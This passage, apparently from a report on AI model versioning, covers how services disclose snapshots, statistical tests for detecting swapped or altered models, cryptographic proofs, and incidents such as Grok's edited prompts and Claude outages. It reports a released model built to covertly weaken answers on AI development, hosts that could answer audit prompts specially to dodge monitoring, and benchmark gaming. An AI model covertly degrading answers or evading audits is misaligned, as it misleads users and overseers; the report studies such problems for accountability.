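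None of the seven developers that offer both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot is running. A ChatGPT user may therefore be unable to match a safety score to the version they are using, even if an API customer can match it to an identifier.

### What the hosts show

Six of the seven hosts met three of the four criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. One criterion covers deployment details, such as quantisation, and only Together AI met it. The other five hosts that met three criteria must therefore have met all the remaining ones, including the one on immutable deployment identifiers. Replicate labels its deployments with content hashes, but it earned the same point for that criterion as hosts with weaker identifiers.

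Abraham and Bucknall treat Replicate as proof that binding a name to an exact artefact is technically feasible, and the example is convincing on that point. But Replicate mostly serves other developers' models. A company that keeps its own weights secret may have non-technical reasons not to publish a hash. For example, it may make small changes often and not want competitors to count them.

Services can also retire the same model on different dates. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed its version until 10 September. For those 143 days, an auditor could still have repeated an old evaluation, but only on Amazon's serving stack, so any difference in the score might have come from the stack.

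### The highest score of several snapshots

Some of the dangerous-capability results in the Opus 4.7 card are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is the cautious choice when the aim is to show that a model cannot help someone build a weapon. If that score is below the level of concern, so are the scores of all the snapshots tested, including the released version if it was one of them.

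The maximum is a poor description of the released model, though. Suppose that *k* snapshots are equally capable, each with an expected score *p* and a standard error *s*. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the expected maximum is

*p* + *d*<sub>k</sub>*s*,

where *d*<sub>k</sub> is about 1.16 for five snapshots and 1.54 for ten. With *p* at 80% and *s* at 4 percentage points, as on a test of 100 questions, the best of five snapshots would score about 85% and the best of ten about 86%. An auditor who later tested the released model and got 80% might suspect that the company had changed it. Comparing the maxima of two models is also misleading if the developer tested more snapshots of one than of the other.

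Readers also can't assume that a version without safeguards always scores highest. McCaslin and colleagues point out that on two chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's o1 report, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without. They suggest that training a model to stop refusing may have damaged its abilities. A developer can avoid all of these problems by publishing each snapshot's score, marking which snapshot was released, and including the maximum score for the risk assessment.

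When higher scores are better, as with refusal rates or general ability, taking the maximum makes the model look better than it is. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known mismatch between a tested and a released model involved LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an LMArena score that put it in second place. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that nobody could download. Meta's announcement used that phrase, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised to optimise for human preferences. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it a few days later.

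LMArena listed the tested model under its own label, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which distinguished it from the released one. The confusion came from attaching the score to the product's name, which everyone else took to mean the downloadable weights. Meta's claim failed at premise 2. A hash of the tested weights beside the score would have let anyone with the download see that the files were different.

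### When should a change lead to a new evaluation?

A link between a score and a snapshot is of little use if the provider later changes the system without telling anyone. Abraham and Bucknall consider terms like "material change", which current rules use to decide when a company has to act, too vague. They propose three triggers instead:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider has to do |
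|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores shift beyond a threshold, refusals change significantly, or a new dangerous capability appears | Evaluate the system again in full |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a filter, the router, the tools or the tokenizer | Disclose the change within a fixed period |

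The component trigger is the easiest to apply because the provider knows when it changes a filter and does not need to measure anything. But a company that adjusts its prompts every day would produce hundreds of entries a year, most of them unimportant to most customers.

To apply the capability trigger, the provider has to run at least part of the evaluation after every change, with enough questions to tell whether the score has really moved beyond the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 percentage points and the test, as above, has 100 questions and an expected score of 80%. The difference between two runs has a standard error of √2 × 4, or about 5.7 points, so an unchanged model would cross the threshold about a third of the time. With 2,000 questions this would almost never happen, but the provider would have to pay for the larger test after every change. Abraham and Bucknall expect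 companies to object to such costs, to greater exposure to audits and to losing the freedom to change their systems quickly. They answer that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules about disclosing and re-testing changes, though they acknowledge that AI systems do not pose identical risks.

Companies could also game the thresholds. A provider that knows the test prompts can keep its answers to them stable while the rest of the model's behaviour shifts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving trusted outsiders a private set, but concede that this would only reduce the problem. A provider could also avoid the trigger by making changes in small steps. If each update moves a score by 2 points and the limit is 5, ten updates in the same direction move it by 20 without setting off the trigger. To prevent this, the provider would have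 to compare each new version with the last one it evaluated in full, rather than with the previous one.

Outsiders also need permission to test models. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms of service that either restrict benchmarking or contain broader clauses about competing products that could discourage it. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking, although the company earned one of the study's highest transparency scores. The broader clauses are harder to interpret, and an academic who publishes test results may never face a complaint. Abraham and Bucknall want the law to protect people who test models in good faith for research or oversight, perhaps on condition that they disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider. Without such protection, a provider might be the only party able to check whether its model had drifted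 without legal risk.

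## Testing whether a service runs the version it names

A customer who cannot see the weights behind a service can still send it prompts and compare the answers with those from a trusted source. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem, which means deciding whether the same process produced two sets of data. The test assumes that the service and the trusted source have the same distribution of answers, and reports a difference if the data would be very unlikely under that assumption. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference.

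For an open-weight model, the customer can download and run the published weights and use them as the trusted source to compare with the service. This tests the third premise behind a published score, that the service is running the artefact it names. For a model with secret weights, customers usually have to compare the service with itself at an earlier date. An alarm means that something has changed, but the test would miss a service that ran the same wrong model on both dates.

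### Why identical requests get different answers

At temperature 0 the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so identical requests should get identical answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) describes a test that sent a large Qwen model the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at this setting. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

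A model can answer the same prompt differently because of rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1. Graphics processors split long sums into pieces, and the software chooses how to split them partly by how many requests it is processing at once, so other customers' traffic affects the order of addition for a given request. The effect on the logits is tiny, but it can determine which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token.

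Batch-invariant inference adds the numbers for each request in the same order however busy the server is. When Thinking Machines switched it on, all 1,000 answers were identical. It also slowed the server. In a separate trial on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Two widely used inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer similar modes. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that these modes could take up to 10.3 times as long per token as normal operation. Their own method, which fixes only the few choices that depend on the batch, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. They also found that without such a mode, changing only the load on SGLang changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems.

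If a host used batch-invariant inference, customers could save one answer and repeat the request the next day, and any difference would mean that the model, software or hardware had changed. Comparing the host's answer with one from the customer's own copy of the weights would still be difficult, because the order in which numbers are added also depends on the type of processor and the software. Even on one machine and in a deterministic mode, the logits a model produces when it generates a text token by token can differ from those it produces when it reads the same text in one pass. *Vosti* (2026) compared the two for Llama-3.1-8B and found that only 3 of 384 pairs matched exactly in one configuration of SGLang's deterministic mode. This matters because auditors normally check a host's answer by having the model read it in one pass.

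### Comparing samples of whole answers

Since exact comparison rarely works, most tests compare many answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If *k* is that count, the distance between the reference and the service is

*D* = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)],

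where *y* and *y*′ are reference answers to a prompt, *z* and *z*′ are the service's answers to it, and E means the average over pairs. This is a version of a standard measure, the maximum mean discrepancy. If the answers are single words, and the reference says "yes" with probability *p* and the service with probability *q*, the formula reduces to 2(*p* − *q*)². Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 give a distance of 0.18.

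Chance alone will produce some distance between the two sets of answers, and a permutation test estimates how much. The auditor pools all the answers, splits them randomly into two new groups, recalculates *D*, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If only four of the shuffled distances are at least as large as the original, the p-value is 0.004, and the auditor can be fairly confident that the two sources differ.

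Counting matches position by position makes the test efficient, but it can miss some differences. Suppose the reference answers "red red" or "blue blue" and the service answers "red blue" or "blue red", with each answer given half the time. Both words are equally common in each position, so *D* is zero even though the two never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because the differences they expect in practice, such as those from quantisation, do affect the counts.

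In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and models with a hidden statistical watermark. It was much less likely to detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It always detected the replacement of one model with another, except when both were Llama models. For example, it detected 75% of swaps between the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1.

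In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, each serving one of four Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had released, even though a service could pass by matching either the full-precision or the 16-bit version. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and its Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test could not show why an endpoint differed. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, and says that the company did not see the results before publication. These companies have since changed their models and software many times, so the count of 11 is now of historical interest.

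### Honest hosts that look dishonest

A service can fail this kind of test while running the right weights. Many hosts add a system prompt or adjust the sampling settings without documenting it, and Hu and colleagues found that even a small change in temperature can alter the answers considerably. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that when a service added a system prompt, Model Equality Testing raised a false alarm 67% of the time, and a test based on token ranks did so 53% of the time. The paper's own test, which compares the tools a model chooses to call, was wrong 7% of the time. *CertClaim* (2026) objects that a new system prompt or sampling preset may change the choice of tools too.

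Another solution is to decide in advance which settings count as honest, and to raise an alarm only if none of them explains the answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, do this to catch hosts that send a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. The auditor runs the claimed model and calculates how surprising it finds each answer:

*z* = Σ(*s*<sub>t</sub> − *H*<sub>t</sub>) / √(Σσ<sub>t</sub>²).

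Here *s*<sub>t</sub> is minus the log probability of the token at position *t*, *H*<sub>t</sub> is its expected value under the model, and σ<sub>t</sub>² is its variance. The auditor picks the temperature that brings the average *z* closest to zero and counts the answers that still score above 3. An unusual setting tends to shift all the answers together, so adjusting the temperature removes most of its effect, but answers from another model stay surprising at any temperature. The auditor sets the alarm threshold by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 honest configurations.

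On 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest, the new test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a cheaper model answered 10% of 200 simulated requests, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Model Equality Testing and the rank test detected nothing in this comparison, because thresholds loose enough for all the honest configurations left them with no power. But on long answers, the new test missed one service running the previous release of Qwen at least 93% of the time, even when that service handled a quarter of the requests. It also flagged one host in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, although that host openly documents the system prompt it adds.

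Outsiders cannot run a closed model themselves, but they can compare a reseller's service with the developer's own. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the model tends to repeat the same wrong answers. It detected all 155 substitutions its designers tried and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Sixteen comparisons are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a test with a 17% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising none.

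### Tracking log probabilities

All these tests need hundreds of answers, which makes them expensive to repeat every hour. Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper method that uses the log probabilities some services return with each token. They send the letter "x", request one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. In 2025, 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned log probabilities.

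To compare two periods, the auditor averages each token's log probability within each period. If *a*<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>i</sub> are the two averages for token *i*, and *n* tokens appeared in total, the statistic is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ|*a*<sub>i</sub> − *b*<sub>i</sub>|.

Suppose three tokens had average log probabilities of −0.20, −2.10 and −3.50 yesterday and −0.26, −1.92 and −3.44 today. The absolute differences are 0.06, 0.18 and 0.06, so their mean, *S*, is 0.10. A permutation test then shows whether ordinary fluctuations could explain a difference that large.

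Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 variants of five open-weight models. They made the variants by training the models a little further, deleting some weights or adding random noise. They measured each method by its AUC, the probability that the method gives a higher score to a comparison with an altered model than to a comparison of the original with itself.

| Method | AUC | Cost of one year of hourly sampling |
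|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. Log-probability tracking is more than 2,000 times cheaper than the algebra questions, but it may not be more accurate, because the two methods' confidence intervals overlap. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less than ordinary training.

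The $0.14 pays for one request an hour. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten companies in this way for over four months, comparing each endpoint's latest 24 results with the previous 24. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models, partly because roughly four fifths of the endpoints served such models. They found no suspected changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

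There was no ground truth to confirm any of these changes. Chauvin and colleagues had asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, although Nebius AI said that it makes changes regularly. The paper concludes that undocumented changes are "both detectable and prevalent". Its data support only the weaker claim that large, sudden shifts are common on these services, and a move to different hardware might explain some of them.

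### False alarms at hourly intervals

An auditor who tests every hour has to worry about false alarms even if each test is reliable. At a 1% error rate, a service that never changes would produce

24 × 365 × 0.01 ≈ 88

false alarms a year. If the service really changed once a year, only about one alarm in 89 would be correct. Across 189 endpoints, the auditor would have more than 16,000 false alarms to investigate. A threshold of 0.1% would still give nine a year per endpoint.

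One remedy is to repeat the test after each alarm and count the alarm only if the repeat test also raises one. If the two tests were independent, this would reduce the 88 false alarms to about one. The tests are not fully independent, because two tests an hour apart may both fall in a busy period or reach the same group of machines.

Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter rule for the 189 endpoints. They reported a change only if *S* was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also greater than 1.0. An *S* of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities changed by a typical factor of about 2.7. This rule should exclude nearly all ordinary noise, but nobody knows its exact false-alarm rate. It also made the monitoring much less sensitive than the laboratory tests, in which the method could detect a single training step. The 37 suspected changes therefore probably leave out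 many small ones.

### Using only output tokens

Most services do not return log probabilities. In 2026, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, introduced a method that needs only the first token of each answer. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied, which they call border inputs. If the tokens have logits *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub>, the odds of getting the first one at temperature *T* are

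exp((*z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub>)/*T*).

If the logits are equal, the odds are 1 to 1 at any temperature. If an update then raises *z*<sub>1</sub> by 0.01, the odds at temperature 1 become 1.01 to 1, a change that would take well over 100,000 requests to notice. At temperature 0.001 they become about 22,000 to 1, so the second token almost never appears.

The method has three steps:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0, and keep those that produce more than one token.
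2. Send five of these prompts 50 times each, and record how often each token appears.
3. At every later check, send each of the five prompts three times and compare the results with the record.

Exact ties between two tokens should almost never happen in theory, but rounding creates some, and batching noise lets both tokens appear. The method therefore depends on the same noise that makes other comparisons difficult. A host that switched to batch-invariant inference would probably have no border inputs, but auditors could then check whether its answers stayed identical.

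Each prompt gets only three answers, so if two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will be the same token a quarter of the time. This will happen for all five prompts at once in about one check in 1,000. In a trial on commercial services, Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted a change only if the new pattern lasted at least four days.

On altered open-weight models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, while Model Equality Testing at temperature 0 reached 0.88 for $67 a year. The method costs more than log-probability tracking because it sends 15 requests an hour instead of one, but it works on more services. A search of 131 endpoints found border inputs on 78% of them. The search failed on two Amazon endpoints because they hide the model's reasoning, which includes the first token.

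The commercial trial checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's changelog independently supports one of these findings. Its entry for 29 January records that the company redirected Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many weights. Two more changes may be related to another redirection in that changelog, although they occurred at other companies. One confirmed case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but it is better evidence than the 2025 monitoring produced.

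### Model makers' checks on outside hosts

The developer of an open-weight model knows its intended settings and has a reference service to compare other hosts with. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, began publishing such comparisons in 2025. It complained in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that the model's performance was inconsistent across hosts and that customers had no easy way to check. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some hosts were only 61–72% similar to the reference on rough measures of how the model calls tools.

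Moonshot later released a broader tool along with its Kimi K2.6 model. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, wrong sampling settings caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported, so the first of the tool's six checks covers these settings. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* explains that this check sends requests with settings the model does not allow, such as a different temperature, and the host passes only if it rejects them. A host that lets its customers choose the temperature will fail this check even if its weights are correct.

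The other five checks are benchmarks, each targeting a likely fault. A five-minute test of reading text in images shows whether image processing works at all, and a second image test covers a wider range of images. Mathematics problems with very long answers expose quantisation damage and memory bugs that short tests miss. The remaining two cover tool calls and programming, though Moonshot has not published the programming test. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot also plans a public leaderboard and gives hosts early access to models for testing, so they can fix problems before customers notice.

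These benchmarks are better evidence of a service's quality than a shift in one token's log probabilities, but weaker evidence of which version it runs, since a lightly quantised model could pass them all. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it competes with the hosts it grades. Publishing most of the tests reduces this conflict of interest because hosts can rerun them and dispute the results, but it also lets a dishonest host recognise the questions.

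### Evidence from the provider

Providers can make checking much easier by supplying evidence with their answers. The simplest kind is the random seed. Many inference programs choose each token by adding random numbers to the logits and taking the highest total, ℓ<sub>i</sub> + *T*g<sub>i</sub>, where ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the logit of token *i* and the seed determines every g<sub>i</sub>. A verifier who has the weights and the seed can work out which token should have won. If the verifier gets token *v* and the provider returned token *c*, the size of the discrepancy is

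δ = (ℓ<sub>v</sub> + *T*g<sub>v</sub>) − (ℓ<sub>c</sub> + *T*g<sub>c</sub>).

Rounding noise occasionally changes the winning token even when the provider is honest, but only when two totals are close, so δ stays small. Karvonen and colleagues report that provider and verifier agreed on over 98% of tokens, and that 300 tokens were enough to identify a 4-bit quantised model almost perfectly. Small changes in temperature were harder to detect when the provider and verifier used different processors. The provider does no extra computation, and the verifier can process a finished answer several times faster than the provider generated it. The seed has to be fixed in advance, or a provider could try seeds until one produced the text it wanted. Sampling at temperature 0 uses no random numbers, so anyone can already use this method to test a service that hosts open-weight models without its cooperation.

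**Inference fingerprints** record part of the model's internal calculation. In TOPLOC, a method from 2025, the provider sends a compressed record of the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer. The verifier runs the same text through the weights and compares the values. Karvonen and colleagues, who propose a rival fingerprint, say that TOPLOC's threshold is too loose to detect quantisation. Their fingerprint identified 4-bit quantisation from two tokens, with 25–75% less data than earlier methods, which typically send 5 to 20 bytes per token. No such fingerprint can show that the model chose the words, because a provider could write any text, run it through the correct model afterwards, and send a valid fingerprint.

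Both the seed and fingerprint methods require the verifier to have the model's weights. For a closed model, the verifier could be an auditor working inside the company or an outside body that the company entrusts with a copy.

**Hardware attestation** avoids this requirement. Some processors can hash the software they load and sign the result with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer sends a fresh random number, the chip includes it in the signed statement, and the customer checks the signature and compares the hash with a published one. If the hashed program also checks the hash of the weights and encrypts its replies, the customer has evidence that this program and these weights produced the answer. The model runs normally, so the method mainly adds the need for suitable chips and the work of encrypting data that moves between them.

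The customer has to trust the chip manufacturer's keys and design. The customer also has to trust whoever inspected the measured program, because a program that secretly redirects requests would still produce a valid hash. Physical security is a particular concern because the provider owns the building that houses the chips, and researchers with physical access have broken protections of this kind.

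**Zero-knowledge proofs** replace trust in the chip with mathematics. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, similar to a hash, and then proves that it calculated an answer correctly from the committed weights without revealing them. The obstacle is speed. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model, and a 2025 system that took 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-weight model. At zkLLM's speed, proving a 2,000-token answer one token at a time would take

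803 × 2,000 ≈ 1.6 million seconds,

or more than 18 days. They add another 23 days for commitments, which is probably too pessimistic, because a provider should be able to commit to fixed weights once and reuse the result.

These figures may be out of date, since proving times were falling quickly. A 2022 system that Gao and colleagues mention took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million weights, and zkLLM's model has about 190 times as many. Even so, a system 100 times faster than zkLLM would need over four hours to prove the 2,000-token answer. Providers could prove only a random sample of answers, but this would work only if they could not tell in advance which answers would be chosen.

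Attestation or a zero-knowledge proof can show that a service runs the weights somebody evaluated only if the evaluator recorded the same hash or commitment. Any filter that edits the answer after the proven calculation needs separate evidence.

### What an alarm leaves open

| Method | Cause of a change | Importance of a change | Special treatment of test requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Not shown | Gives a distance, which is a rough guide | Possible |
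| Log-probability tracking | Not shown | Not shown | Possible; "x" is easy to recognise |
| Border inputs | Not shown | Not shown | Possible; the prompts are unusual |
| Vendor verifiers | Sometimes suggested by which check fails | Shown for the tested tasks | Possible; most of the questions are public |
| Seeds and fingerprints | Not shown | Not shown | Prevented if verifiers pick past answers at random |
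| Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs | Not shown, though a new hash may identify the changed part | Not shown | Prevented for every answer that carries valid evidence |

A provider could hide an update by still using the old model for requests that contain only "x". Auditors can make this harder by varying their prompts and sending some that look like ordinary traffic. Chauvin and colleagues argue that a provider caught doing this would suffer more than one that had simply failed to announce an update. Monitoring can also fail without deliberate evasion. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests there, although its own API still accepted them.

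The size of a statistical difference is a poor guide to its importance. When Gao and colleagues compared services on programming problems, the statistical distance between two services explained about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores. Some pairs were far apart but equally inaccurate because they failed in different ways. In the log-probability study, one of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial edit to a tokenizer, since the tokens' text changed but their probabilities did not.

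Measures that people can interpret may help. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features of the text such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary, so an alarm comes with a description of what is different. For a bank or a hospital, the most useful follow-up is to rerun its own tests. These may be expensive, but a one-token check that costs a few dollars a year can show when to run them.

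## Changes in behaviour that version records miss

A published test score describes a service only if the differences between the test and the service do not affect what the test measured. Since 2025, several companies have publicly explained why a model misbehaved or got worse while its name stayed the same, which provides real cases for checking whether such differences matter. Most of the explanations come from the companies themselves, and outsiders usually cannot confirm the causes.

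### Grok's system prompt

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to users on the social network X. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which a faulty system prompt shaped Grok's answers to X users. xAI blamed employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

In May, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI dated the change to Grok's system prompt to the early hours of 14 May. Users noticed the change, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. Whoever edited the prompt had bypassed xAI's review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company promised stricter review, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of the prompts on GitHub, where anyone could see each edit.

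The published prompts were incomplete. On the night of 7 July, an update to another part of the code brought back old instructions that xAI had stopped using, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, read the published prompts and guessed that the cause was a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. In its own account, which Willison (2025) reproduces, xAI blamed other lines, including one that told Grok it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison recommended updating it automatically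 whenever a new prompt goes live.

xAI found the responsible lines with ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt and checking whether the behaviour goes away. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected to blaming the prompt alone, because a small prompt edit does not push other companies' models into racism. Both explanations can be right. The old instructions may have triggered the behaviour, and the model's training may have left it unusually easy to trigger.

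A few days later, Grok 4 had a related problem with a different cause. It had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". Its answer could change when the web changed, without any edit to the weights or the prompt. xAI fixed this by instructing Grok not to rely on outside sources about its own identity, and that edit does appear in the public repository.

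### Three faults behind Claude's names

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

One was a routing error that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming option with much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Once a user's request reached the wrong type of server, their follow-up questions were likely to go there too, so some people had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

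Another fault, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's chips, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.

The third had a longer history. Claude chooses each token from a list of the most probable ones. On Google's chips, some steps of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped off the list. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025, its engineers corrected the precision and removed the workaround. This exposed a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the top tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes.

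Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. If the first drops out, the software rescales the others to 0.67 and 0.33. The second token then appears two thirds of the time when it should appear a fifth of the time, even though the weights may be correct.

Anthropic's evaluations did not catch the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The small share of affected requests would have made them hard to catch anyway. If a faulty server cut accuracy on some test from 80% to 40% and received 0.8% of the requests, average accuracy would fall by only

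0.008 × 40 = 0.32 percentage points.

To have an 80% chance of noticing the routing error at a 5% false-alarm rate, Anthropic would need to compare two runs of about 245,000 questions each. With 16% of requests affected, about 700 questions per run would be enough. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Anthropic's public status page, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the error began.

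### Claude Fable 5's safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, was for selected organisations. Anthropic found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Mythos 5, similar to the level in Claude Opus 4.8. It stated that Fable 5's alignment would be similar to Mythos 5's because the underlying model is the same.

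For that measure, the inference is fairly safe because the requests that Fable 5's filters redirected went to Opus 4.8, which had scored about the same. But Mythos 5's score on a biology test run without the filters would be a poor guide to Fable 5, because Opus 4.8 answered most of the biology requests sent to Fable 5.

Users could see those redirections, but Fable 5 was also designed to weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card, and readers found it within hours of the launch (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect 0.03% of traffic overall, but an AI researcher might have had most of a day's requests weakened and then published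 a misleadingly low score for the model.

Anthropic apologised the next day and promised to make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company as saying it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, so it takes longer to make robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. This is a real trade-off, but a user who gets a bad answer also needs to know whether the model failed or a safeguard intervened, and users could not determine that for any particular answer from the system card.

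Anthropic now labels each redirected answer in its apps with the model that wrote it, but the rules for redirection have become more complicated. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, flagged biology requests currently go to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. API customers get no substitute answer unless they set one up. Anthropic updated the biology filter on its own platform on 6 August, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. The filters also check files and search results, so a web page can cause a redirection even if the user's question is harmless. A record that gives only `claude-fable-5` and a date includes none of these details.

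### Coding assistants in 2026

Developers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained again in early 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes to the tool. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster, and announced this inside the product. It later set the tool to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so Claude kept losing its reasons for earlier edits. Anthropic also added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's messages, and the quality of its code fell. Customers who called the same models through the API were unaffected.

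Many Anthropic employees were using different builds of Claude Code from the ones customers had, which made the problems harder to find. InfoQ (2026) describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but the symptoms in the two accounts match closely.

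OpenAI has received similar complaints about Codex, its programming tool. In February 2026, a user who had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that it had become slower and felt different. The user's logs, posted in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), listed the responding model as `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that the company was rerouting requests from accounts flagged by its safety checks and was still adding notices to its apps. This rerouting may explain the change, although the user reported having already passed OpenAI's verification.

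In October 2025, the Codex team investigated complaints of a steady decline in the tool. It found several small issues, along with shifts in behaviour that new features had encouraged, but no single large problem that would explain the decline (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). In a less well-documented case, *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J) reports that the head of Codex acknowledged in May 2026 that two bugs had degraded GPT-5.5 in the tool for 48 hours.

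| Case | Duration | Who noticed | Record that would have shown the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, edited prompt | Several hours, 14 May 2025 | Users | Log of every prompt in use |
| Grok, old instructions | 16 hours, 7–8 July 2025 | xAI, by its own account | Full text sent to the model |
| Claude, routing error | 5 August to 16–18 September 2025 | Users | Type of server for each request |
| Claude, stray characters | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Users | Server configuration history |
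| Claude, token selection | Late August to 12 September 2025 | Anthropic, after complaints | Release of the inference software |
| Fable 5, hidden limit | From 9 June 2026; Anthropic began removing it that week | Readers of the system card | A label on each affected answer |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Users | Reasoning setting in each request |
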